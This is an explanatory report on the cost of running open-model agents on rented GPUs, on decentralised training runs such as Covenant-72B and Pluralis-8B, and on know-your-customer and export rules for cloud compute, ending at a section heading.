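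- a price of $10.85 per B300-hour, as in November 2026, or $86.80 an hour for the server
- an output of 20 tokens a second per agent, the slowest service that Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) counts as acceptable for this model
- enough work to keep every session busy

On these assumptions,

384 × 20 × 3,600 ÷ 86.80 ≈ 320,000 output tokens per dollar

and an agent costs about $0.23 an hour.

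| Budget | Servers and time | Agents at once | Agent-hours | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 for 11½ hours | 384 | 4,400 | 320 million |
| $10,000 | 1 for 5 days | 384 | 44,000 | 3.2 billion |
| $100,000 | 1 for 48 days | 384 | 440,000 | 32 billion |
| $1 million | 16 for 30 days | 6,100 | 4.4 million | 320 billion |
| $10 million | 160 for 30 days | 61,000 | 44 million | 3.2 trillion |

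The 44,000 agent-hours in the second row are as many hours as one full-time employee works in 21 years. The comparison is loose because an agent can work much faster than a person and may also get the task wrong.

The token estimate is probably high, because agents spend part of their time waiting for tools or processing input. Even so, a dollar at the reference rate buys enough FLOP for 4.3 million tokens from DeepSeek V4 Pro, 13 times as many as in this estimate. The B300s in the example use only about 4% of their peak 16-bit speed to write tokens.

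The choice of chip affects the cost per agent more than anything else in the calculation. Nvidia reports results from AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that adds agents to a system until the service becomes too slow. A GB300 rack ran 57.5 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents per GPU, compared with 1.4 on an H200. Eight H200s would run about 11 agents at $4.90 per agent-hour at November prices, more than 20 times the cost on the B300s.

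Memory explains part of the difference. At 4 bits, the model leaves about 260 GB for all the caches on a server with eight H200s and 1,440 GB on one with eight B300s. Eight H100s don't have enough memory to hold the model. Software may also explain part of the gap, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200s and expects that its setup could be improved.

Session length also affects the results. Inputs in AA-AgentPerf average about 27,000 tokens, much less than in AgentX. A team whose agents read whole code libraries should expect to run fewer agents per server.

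Someone who needs only one agent would waste nearly all of a rented server's capacity. They can instead buy tokens from a company that hosts the model, or run a smaller model on a gaming card. If a 5090 runs Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B at a tenth of its memory-speed ceiling, it would generate 110 tokens a second. At a rental price of $0.28 an hour, that is about 1.4 million tokens per dollar, four times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro would generate on the B300s. A hobbyist with $1,000 could run either 384 strong agents for half a day or one weaker agent for five months.

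Running a frontier model takes much more hardware. Li and Bye estimated how many agents could run on all the AI chips that memory shipments from 2025 to 2027 would support. They converted the projected memory into GB300-equivalent chips and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run, which gave about 1.9 billion agents for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For today's most capable models, Epoch AI gives 33 to 171 million agents, and Stewart gives 30 to 60 million for Claude Fable 5.

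One frontier agent needs as much hardware as 11 to 58 DeepSeek agents. The hardware that $10 million can rent for a month could run 61,000 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only about 1,100 to 5,500 copies of a frontier model. The frontier figures are rougher because the labs do not publish their models' sizes and the estimate relies partly on what an hour of agent work costs.

According to Stewart, David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance fell by about 47% a quarter over three years. At that rate, a task that cost $13,000 a year ago would cost about $1,000 today.

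### Does the lag keep small users behind?

A half-year lag is short for tasks of fixed difficulty. Once an open model can find a certain kind of software weakness, anyone who can run the model can look for that weakness, even if closed models have since improved. On the cyber index, GLM-5.3 in October 2026 roughly matched the closed models available in March or April. Closed labs can also refuse requests, ban accounts or withdraw a model, but nobody can withdraw copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, and those people can fine-tune the model to weaken its refusals.

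Small users can also partly make up for weaker models by making many attempts at a task. If a program can check the answer, as when code must pass a test, a team can have hundreds of cheap agents try and keep an answer that passes. This works less well for tasks such as writing a business plan, where judging the attempts takes skill and time.

The lag between open and closed models matters more when people running open models compete with the frontier labs. Closed models may find weaknesses in software, and help to fix them, months before open models can exploit them, but defenders benefit only if they make the fixes in that time. When AI progress speeds up, a lag of the same number of months means a larger difference in ability.

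Small differences in reliability also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from errors, it has a 13% chance of completing 200 steps. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 82%. Agents correct some of their mistakes, so the real difference is smaller, but it helps explain why two models with similar benchmark scores can feel different in use. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met its standard for employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

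A small team can more easily close the gap in the tools around a model. Free programs let an open model edit files, run code and search the web, although the team has to set them up and maintain them itself. It has no similar way to make up for running fewer copies of the model. OpenAI's researchers were doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The 160 servers in the $10 million example are equal to about 2,900 H100s, and the team can afford them for only a month.

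## Can many small owners pool their machines to train a large model?

At least 70 participants trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter language model, by linking their servers over the internet. The run took about 4.8×10^23 FLOP, based on figures in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). It appears to be the largest run of its kind. At the reference rate, a single customer could rent that much compute for $1.1 million.

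Different owners can train one model together over ordinary internet connections, an approach called decentralised training. But these efforts haven't yet gathered more compute than a well-funded start-up can rent, and most of their compute has come from data-centre GPUs, not gaming cards in people's homes.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

GPUs that train copies of one model have to average their corrections at every step to keep the copies the same, so the faster GPUs have to wait for the slowest.

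For a model of 10 billion parameters, the corrections take up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits, and the usual way of averaging them sends about twice that from each machine. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second. One exchange then takes

2 × (10^10 × 16 bits) ÷ (6×10^7 bits per second) ≈ 5,300 seconds,

or about an hour and a half. The links inside an H100 server carry the same data in less than a tenth of a second. Training on 1 trillion tokens, at 8 million tokens a step, takes 125,000 steps, so the home connection would spend 21 years on exchanges alone. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, Epoch AI's estimate is 5,000 years.

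### Training alone, then averaging

Researchers at Google DeepMind found that machines can exchange far less often. The method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the text.
2. Each site trains alone in the ordinary way for hundreds of steps (500 in the main experiment).
3. Each site compares its new parameters with the ones it started from, which gives the total change it made.
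4. The sites send each other these changes and average them.
5. They apply the average to the shared model, along with some of the movement from earlier rounds, and start again from the result.

Exchanging changes only once every 500 steps cuts the 21 years in the example to about 15 days. Rounding the changes to fewer bits saves more time. In *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) describe training a model of 10 billion parameters across three continents, with the changes rounded to 8 bits. The servers trained independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent one to seven minutes averaging their changes.

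Covenant-72B reduced the data sent even further. Each server sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096, rounded to 2 bits, and kept track of the rest to send later. This made each upload 146 times smaller. Each round had 20 minutes of training and an average of 70 seconds of data exchange. This is still a lot of data for a home connection. Each server uploaded about 2 gigabytes per round and downloaded the same amount from each of the other contributors, which would take around 40 minutes at 100 megabits per second.

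### Splitting the model across smaller cards

DiLoCo needs a full copy of the model at every site. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model of 10 billion parameters takes 160 gigabytes, five times the memory of an RTX 5090. To train a model that size on gaming cards, a project has to split it into stages of a few layers each and put one stage on each card. The cards then pass intermediate results forward through the stages and back again for every piece of text.

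Those hand-overs are slow too. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* (Snewin) gives an example from Pluralis Research, which builds software for pooled training. In a model of 7.5 billion parameters, the results for one passage of about 4,000 tokens take up 67 megabytes and take five seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. Pluralis changed the model's design to shrink the results to a hundredth of that size, which cuts the time to 0.05 seconds.

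*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis used this to train Pluralis-8B. The model had seven stages, with between 8 and about 16 machines holding copies of each. Separate programs sent each passage through one machine per stage, favouring fast machines and avoiding any that had dropped out. Every 20 steps, machines holding the same stage averaged 5% of their parameters in the background. Bandwidth above the required 200 megabits per second did not affect how much work a machine did. Machines with the slowest response times completed about 40% fewer batches than those with the fastest, partly because they also tended to have weaker cards.

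### Quality, dropouts and cheating

Training across separate sites uses compute less efficiently. In DiLoCo's main experiment, eight sites reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.02. One machine that did the same amount of work step by step, taking eight times as long, reached 14.72. Eight machines that exchanged updates at every step did slightly worse than the eight sites, at 15.30. The inefficiency grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, and that a run with 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute as ordinary training. The estimate for 10,000 sites is an extrapolation far beyond anything developers have tried.

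So far, pooling machines seems to make the finished model modestly worse. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with a conventional model that used similar compute. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on almost twice as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and better training data since then probably helped Covenant-72B. Pluralis-8B ended each stretch of training slightly behind a comparison run in a single cluster. That comparison used the same compressed design and covered less than half of the run, so it measures the effect of unreliable machines but not of compression.

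Training can tolerate many dropouts, up to a limit. When Douillard and colleagues discarded half of all updates at random, perplexity rose by only 2.1%. During the 40-day Pluralis-8B run, contributors' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once around step 40,000, the model recovered within a few thousand steps. In Pluralis' smaller experiments, however, quality suffered when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the averaging. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, simulated a different method and found no loss of quality at 86% participation but a sharp drop below about 60%.

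Strangers can also cheat, for example by sending random numbers to collect a reward without doing the work. In the Covenant-72B run, participants earned rewards through a blockchain, and a checking program scored their updates. It tested whether each update made the model better at predicting sample text. It also tested whether the update helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text, since an update copied from someone else would show no such advantage. It scaled down unusually large updates so that none could dominate the average. About 24 participants submitted updates in a typical round, and the program accepted 17.

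Pluralis relied on a central service that admitted only machines running its unmodified software. An earlier run used a version of this check that Snewin calls weak, because it inspects the code and not the work. Both projects therefore kept some central control. A project without good defences can fail quickly. Cruz recalls in *Orion-100B* that when the company Macrocosmos opened a 15-billion-parameter run to the public in June 2025, overload and attacks brought it down almost immediately.

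### The largest runs

The table separates runs on data-centre GPUs from runs that mainly used gaming and workstation cards. The FLOP figures come from the usual rule, except for Pluralis-8B, where Avraham and colleagues report a measured total. The figures for Node0 and Pluralis-13B use the token counts in Pluralis' *What is Agora?*

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Participants and hardware | FLOP | Cost at reference rate |
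|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data-centre GPUs** | | | | | |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 30 sponsors, up to 112 H100s | 6×10^22 | $140,000 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants only | 2.9×10^23 | $690,000 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 70 or more, about 17 at a time, each with at least eight B200s | 4.8×10^23 | $1.1 million |
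| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s in five data centres | 6.6×10^20 | $1,600 |
| **Mainly gaming and workstation cards** | | | | | |
| Node0-7.5B (2025) | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 303 participants, over 1,700 GPUs | 1.6×10^21 | $3,900 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributed machines, about 60 at a time | 3.1×10^22 | $73,000 |
| Pluralis-13B (2026) | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | Home, cloud and marketplace GPUs | 4.9×10^21 | $12,000 |

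Orion-100B has the most parameters, but Macrocosmos stopped it after two days to save money. The company also obtained all 48 GPUs itself, so the run tested training over slow links but not cooperation between owners.

The Covenant-72B run was open to anyone, but few people could afford the hardware. Cruz puts the rent of a suitable server at about $50 an hour, compared with $1.25 for the single A100 that an Orion participant needs. The training itself was no cheaper in the Orion run. By the two projects' own figures, a dollar bought about 2.7×10^17 FLOP in the Orion run and 2.9×10^17 in the Covenant run, both about two-thirds of the reference rate.

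Pluralis-8B is the best evidence of what gaming cards can do, but many of the contributed machines were probably not in homes. The typical machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory and a download speed of 703 megabits per second, which suggests a server. Of all the machines, 22% used the L40S, a data-centre card. Pluralis says its contributors include people who rent machines from clouds and marketplaces.

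Pluralis also supplied much of the compute. All the GPUs had a combined peak speed equal to about 40 H100s. The company's machines ran the first and last stages and accounted for 30% of that speed. It also kept four machines in each of the five middle stages. If those 20 were the same kind as its other machines, Pluralis provided more than half of the total.

Node0 looks more like a network of home machines, since many participants had connections slower than 100 megabits per second. Its slow links often failed, and some machines averaged with only a tenth of the others. The whole run did as much training as $3,900 would buy.

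Reinforcement learning may suit home machines better, because each machine can independently run the model on problems and send back only text. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way on a network that anyone could join. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part, and those generating attempts at the problems used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

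The machines still need each new version of the model. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a system that publishes 9 gigabytes of new parameters about every ten minutes, and a typical home connection needs at least that long to download them. INTELLECT-2's gains are also unclear. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites tests in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though pooling may not have been the cause.

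### Could pooled training reach the frontier?

Epoch AI concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible, but that participants are unlikely to gather enough compute for it this decade.

INTELLECT-1 used only two simple ways to save bandwidth. Sending each change to the model in 4 bits instead of 8, and sending only a quarter of the changes, would allow a model eight times as large on the same connections. That model would also need about eight times as much text, so training it would take about 64 times the compute. Overlapping the exchange with the next round of training could add another factor of four. Developers have not yet combined all these techniques in a very large run, and Epoch AI expects some of the techniques to fail.

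Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, was more pessimistic in an earlier Transformer article, *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Erdil called it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Covenant-72B weakens that argument for well-connected servers, but nobody has yet disproved it for home computers.

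On the supply of compute, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew fivefold a year. The frontier was still about 1,000 times ahead in December 2025. If both trends held, decentralised training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, and compares two existing networks to judge how far pooling could go:

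- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4×10^18 FLOP/s. A network that fast could perform about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the training of GPT-4.
- Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would build an AI data centre capable of a run of 3×10^27 FLOP.

The Folding@home figure is generous, because it assumes that training would use the full speed of every machine. Pluralis-8B used 24%.

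More recent runs also make the 20-fold trend look too fast. From INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, the compute record rose eightfold, or about fivefold a year, which is no faster than growth at the frontier. Much of the earlier growth came from starting with tiny models. Runs on gaming and workstation cards are still growing from a small base. Pluralis-8B used 19 times as much compute as Node0 had nine months earlier.

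Builders of these networks think volunteers are the wrong comparison. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, made the case for Pluralis more than a year before Epoch AI's assessment. Long accepts that volunteer computing has always been small but points out that far more people join when they earn money. Bitcoin mining drew an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, roughly 70 times the power needed to run the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. Long adds that a higher cost per operation would not matter if the network produced the best model, because customers would pay for it. Pluralis' design supports this plan because no participant ever holds the complete model, so the network could charge for its use and share the income.

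Bitcoin shows that payment can attract a huge amount of equipment, but mining is much easier to organise than training. Miners work independently, and anyone can check their results almost instantly. A training network has to use compute to check updates, and it earns nothing until it has a model that people want to use. Large companies could take its customers by offering cheaper or better models.

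Demand to join pooled runs has been small. Pluralis limited its 2026 run to about 60 outside machines at a time. Machines from 612 different internet addresses tried to join, and those from 208 succeeded. A frontier run would need tens or hundreds of thousands of much faster machines. Even much smaller pooled runs complicate rules based on compute thresholds, which are easiest to apply when the chips are in a few large data centres.

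### How much consumer compute could people pool?

Nobody has a precise figure for how much compute consumer GPUs could supply. Kryś and colleagues called for an estimate but left it to future work. They note that Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak.

A rough bound is possible from graphics card sales, on these assumptions:

- Buyers take 35 million desktop graphics cards a year, and four years' worth are still in use.
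- 3% of the cards have at least 24 gigabytes of memory, the minimum for Pluralis-8B.
- The average suitable card is as fast as an RTX 4090.
- 1% of the owners take part, and leave their cards running for 100 days.
- Utilisation is 20%, about what the middle stages of Pluralis-8B achieved.

The first two assumptions give 4.2 million cards, with the combined peak speed of about 700,000 H100s. If 1% of the owners join, the pool has 42,000 cards and can perform

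42,000 × 1.65×10^14 × 0.20 × 8.64×10^6 ≈ 1.2×10^25 FLOP.

This is 25 times as much as Covenant-72B used. The upper limit, if every owner joined, would be 100 times higher, at about 10^27 FLOP.

The sales figure is a round number, and the share of large cards and the participation rate are guesses. If each guess is wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the result could be as low as 10^24 or as high as 10^26 FLOP. Folding@home attracted almost seven times as many GPUs, but it accepted far weaker ones and peaked early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people wanted to help with research on the virus.

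Electricity alone would cost the pool nearly half as much as renting the same amount of compute. At 0.7 kilowatts and $0.18 per kilowatt-hour, each owner would spend about $300 over the 100 days, and all 42,000 together would spend about $13 million. Renting 1.2×10^25 FLOP at the reference rate would cost $29 million. If a pooled run needed more than about 2.3 times as much compute as a data-centre run to reach the same quality, renting data-centre GPUs would cost less than the owners' electricity.

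## Who checks who is renting the compute?

As of December 2026, no American law requires a cloud company to verify an ordinary customer's identity before renting out a GPU. The closest is an export rule in force since 19 November, which applies only to customers headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, and only above the equivalent of about 760 H100s. An American team could spend $10 million on rented GPUs without any provider having a specific duty to check who it was. Sanctions law forbids American companies from serving anyone on the Treasury Department's sanctions list, whatever the size of the order, but it doesn't prescribe an identity check.

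Banks have to verify their customers' identities, a practice called know-your-customer, or KYC. Proposals to apply KYC to compute have different aims. A scheme to prevent hacking has to cover every customer, because a hacker may need only one rented server, while a scheme to monitor the most powerful AI models can ignore all but the largest orders. Most recently, American policy has focused on a third aim, stopping Chinese companies from renting chips they aren't allowed to buy.

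### A proposal to check only the largest customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require identity checks on customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model. It suggested starting at the amount used for models such as GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million to train. At the reference rate, $50 million buys about 2.1×10^25 FLOP, five times what the largest of the five budgets buys.

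The scheme would work like this:

1. The provider adds up each customer's chip-hours, which it already records for billing, and converts them to FLOP.
2. It sets warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.
3. Before a customer reaches the threshold, the provider collects the company's registration papers, the names of its directors and the purpose of the work. It also identifies the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it.
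4. It checks these details against government registers and reports customers who match a high-risk profile, for example because nobody can tell where their money comes from.
5. It cuts off any customer who reaches the threshold without passing the check.

The provider would not have to look at the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim accept that this would make it hard to confirm what the customer was doing, since training a model and running one can both take many chips.

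Egan and Heim exempted small customers partly because monitoring every AI project would produce too much information to be useful and would burden the whole industry. A customer who can spend $50 million on a training run can also afford the paperwork, unlike a student. Large orders are also easy to notice because a customer who needs thousands of connected GPUs has to negotiate with a sales team, which may already check whether the customer can pay. Egan and Heim expected most customers to fall either far below the threshold or well above it, so few would be close enough to it to need careful monitoring.

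They knew that some dangerous models need little compute, such as models that raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, but they thought other safeguards would deal with those better. They also left out large-scale inference.

A threshold fixed in 2023 would soon have been out of date. DeepSeek-V3 was a stronger model than the original GPT-4, yet it took about a sixth as much compute as $50 million buys at the reference rate, too little to set off even the first warning. Egan and Heim expected better algorithms to cause this problem and wanted government and industry to review the threshold regularly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that whenever a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed, regulators lower the threshold to match.

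### The 2024 proposal to check foreign customers

The US government's own proposal for checking cloud customers' identities grew out of concern about foreign hackers and set no minimum order size. In January 2021 President Trump signed an executive order on foreign hackers who rent American servers. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The department published its proposal on 29 January 2024, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, took comments until 29 April.

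The proposal covered infrastructure as a service, the rental of basic computing power on which customers run their own software. Renting a GPU by the hour is a typical example. Each provider would have had to write a customer identification programme describing how it would collect, verify and store foreign customers' details. The 2021 order counts free trials as a service, so the rule would have covered even a foreign hobbyist with one GPU. Providers would probably have had to question Americans too, because they can't tell which customers are foreign without asking.

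The Biden administration's October 2023 order on AI added a second duty. Providers would report to the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal didn't say how large the model had to be. *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the Secretary of Commerce was to set the technical limits later.

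Lawyers disagreed about which companies the proposal covered. In *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*, Wilson Sonsini expected it to cover a fairly narrow group, such as the hyperscalers and certain data-centre operators. In *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, Gibson Dunn read it as covering every American infrastructure provider and all their foreign resellers. The proposal's broad definition of the service supports Gibson Dunn's reading, which would include the neoclouds. It is less clear whether marketplaces are covered, since the site takes the payment but someone else owns the machine.

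Nearly three years later, the proposal appears to be dormant. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a public collection of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI model reporting. The identity checks rest on Trump's 2021 order, so the Commerce Department could still finish that part.

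India requires such checks on small customers. Since 2022, its cybersecurity agency has required cloud companies to record customers' verified names, addresses and phone numbers, and their reason for renting, and keep the records for at least five years. China also requires cloud customers to register under their real names.

### Congress and the cloud loophole

American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but for years they put few limits on renting them. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia or the United States.

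*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites reports that China may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. That would raise its total supply of advanced AI compute by about 60%.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over remote access to controlled goods. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Senator David McCormick had introduced the Senate version in December 2025, and it went to the Banking Committee, according to *Remote Access Security Act* on wtfvote.us, an unofficial bill tracker. At the end of July the bill was still waiting for a Senate vote but had a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill, according to *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) by the law firm Freshfields. An earlier version stalled in the Senate after September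 2024.

The Senate version covers only infrastructure, such as rented servers. IAPS considers this too narrow because customers can also train models on managed platforms, where the provider runs the servers and the customer supplies only the data and settings. The House version seems broad enough to cover finished software used over the internet, including access to AI models.

Neither version of the bill sets a compute threshold or requires anyone to show identification. If the bill passes, BIS will decide which chips, customers and quantities to control. The Senate version could reach small renters in principle, because its definition of a "foreign person of concern" includes people under the jurisdiction of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea as well as companies. An American hobbyist would notice it only if providers began asking all customers where they were from.

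A separate bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, but would not require them to. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it on 26 June 2026, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS.

### The rule in force since November 2026

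The Commerce Department acted before the Senate did. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public can still comment on it. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on shipping chips.

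The rule does this by controlling the chips, since the bureau's authority over rental itself is in doubt. A seller needs a licence to export advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that supplies a significant amount of compute to certain customers. These customers are headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or have an ultimate parent company that is. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely.

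A data centre's owner or operator also needs a licence if the centre begins supplying that much compute to such a customer after the chips arrive, even if they had no part in the original export. Data centres already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shop or social network shows each user. Operators must investigate their customers, including their direct and indirect owners, which amounts to a know-your-customer duty for large foreign customers.

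A significant amount means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The TPP of a chip is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second and without sparsity, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100 at 16 bits this gives

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

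At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast but the numbers are half as long, so the TPP is the same. The threshold then corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

or about 330 of the faster B200s. Because TPP measures speed, the amount of training it represents depends on how long the chips run. At 35% utilisation, 760 H100s would perform

760 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.35 × 7.78×10^6 ≈ 2×10^24 FLOP

in 90 days, and at $3 an hour they would cost about $4.9 million. That is more compute than Arcee AI used for the main training phase of Trinity Large and about 60% of what DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. It is far below the level in many other proposals. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that regulatory proposals often cite a speed of 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster, which would take about 100,000 H100s. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, on the other hand, would allow only 16 H100s outside monitored facilities.

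The examples below assume that each customer spends its whole budget over 90 days at a data centre outside the United States.

| Customer | Budget | H100s | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American hobbyist | $1,000 | less than 1 | No |
| British start-up | $1 million | 154 | No |
| British start-up | $10 million | 1,540 | No, because of its headquarters |
| Chinese start-up | $1 million | 154 | Probably not, because of the size |
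| Chinese company | $10 million | 1,540 | Yes |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | $10 million | 1,540 | Yes |

The fourth row is marked "probably" because it is unclear whether data centres must count computing power separately for each customer or add it together. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes computing power supplied to "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each customer, while Morrison Foerster describes the threshold in terms of "companies". If an operator has to add up everything it supplies to customers from these countries, a small Chinese renter could be covered because of what other customers rent. The count also includes linked data centres, which share work as if they were one site. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on both the threshold and the counting method by the deadline of 19 January 2027.

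This part of the rule doesn't cover customers of data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country aren't exported. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing without fully overturning it. The rule was written for companies and barely addresses private individuals, who don't have a headquarters.

The rule also affects where people can rent. Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. A small local cloud company in Singapore may therefore find it harder to get new GPUs, and its customers would have fewer to choose from. The rule would not subject those customers to identity checks.

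### Duties that fall on developers

Other laws also use compute thresholds, but they place the duty on the model's developer. They don't require the cloud company to count a customer's FLOP or tell the authorities.

| Threshold | Cost at the reference rate | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP, European Union | $240,000 | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
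| 10^25 FLOP, European Union | $24 million | Also notify the European Commission, test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft |
| 10^26 FLOP, California | $240 million | Publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents |

$100,000 buys too little compute to reach any of the three thresholds, and $1 million or $10 million buys enough to pass only the first. The 10^23 figure comes from the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, which use it as a sign that a model is general-purpose. It applies to models that can generate text, speech, images or video, and the duties begin when the developer puts the model on the European market. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence can skip most of the documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data.

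The AI Act presumes that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP or more poses systemic risk, and the exemption for open models no longer applies to it. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider this a useful precedent.

California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. A small team would fall far short of both the revenue threshold and the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Even at $1.50 an hour, half the reference price, that much compute would cost $120 million.

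Fine-tuning rarely triggers any of these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model counts as its new developer only if the change uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the Qwen model that was fine-tuned to make s1, a third is about 1.2×10^24 FLOP, which would cost $2.8 million, compared with about $21 for the s1 fine-tuning.

Developers are expected to report a training run that crosses a compute threshold. If they don't, a regulator has to learn about the run some other way, such as from a published paper or an informant. Pooled runs are even harder to trace. Training Covenant-72B, for example, took more than 10^23 FLOP, but no single provider rented out all the machines.

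### What providers ask for

Providers check customers mainly to avoid unpaid bills and stolen cards. The table compares three companies' sign-up requirements in 2025.

| | Amazon (hyperscaler) | Lambda (neocloud) | Vast.ai (marketplace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To open an account | Name, address, email, confirmed phone number and payment card | Email, billing details and payment card | Confirmed email and prepaid credit |
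| Official identity document | Not routinely, but Amazon may ask for one | Not routinely | Not routinely for renters |
| Before a large order | Quota request, and usually a contract | Sales team and contract | No separate step for most rentals |

Amazon knows the most about customers who want fast GPUs, because they have to apply for a quota and often explain what the GPUs are for. Amazon introduced quotas to manage capacity and prevent surprise bills, but an employee may still read the application. Amazon also verifies customers' documents in India, where the law requires it, and could presumably do the same elsewhere.

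How closely a neocloud checks a customer depends on the size of the order. Renting one server by the hour takes little more than a payment card. Before signing a contract for a large cluster, the provider wants to know that the customer can pay the whole amount. A small team with $1 million or more to spend on one cluster therefore goes through a commercial check even though the law doesn't require one.

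Marketplaces look more closely at the people who supply the machines than at those who rent them. When a data centre wants a special label, Vast.ai asks it for proof of its business and security standards, because renters need to trust the hardware. Renters pay in advance, so neither the site nor the host loses money if a renter disappears.

A payment card is an indirect identity check, because the bank that issued it had to verify the holder. The cloud company normally sees only the name and billing address, but the police can ask the bank for the rest. The card therefore helps the police trace someone after a crime, but it does little to show a provider in advance that two customers are working together or who is behind a company.

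### Should the checks extend to small renters?

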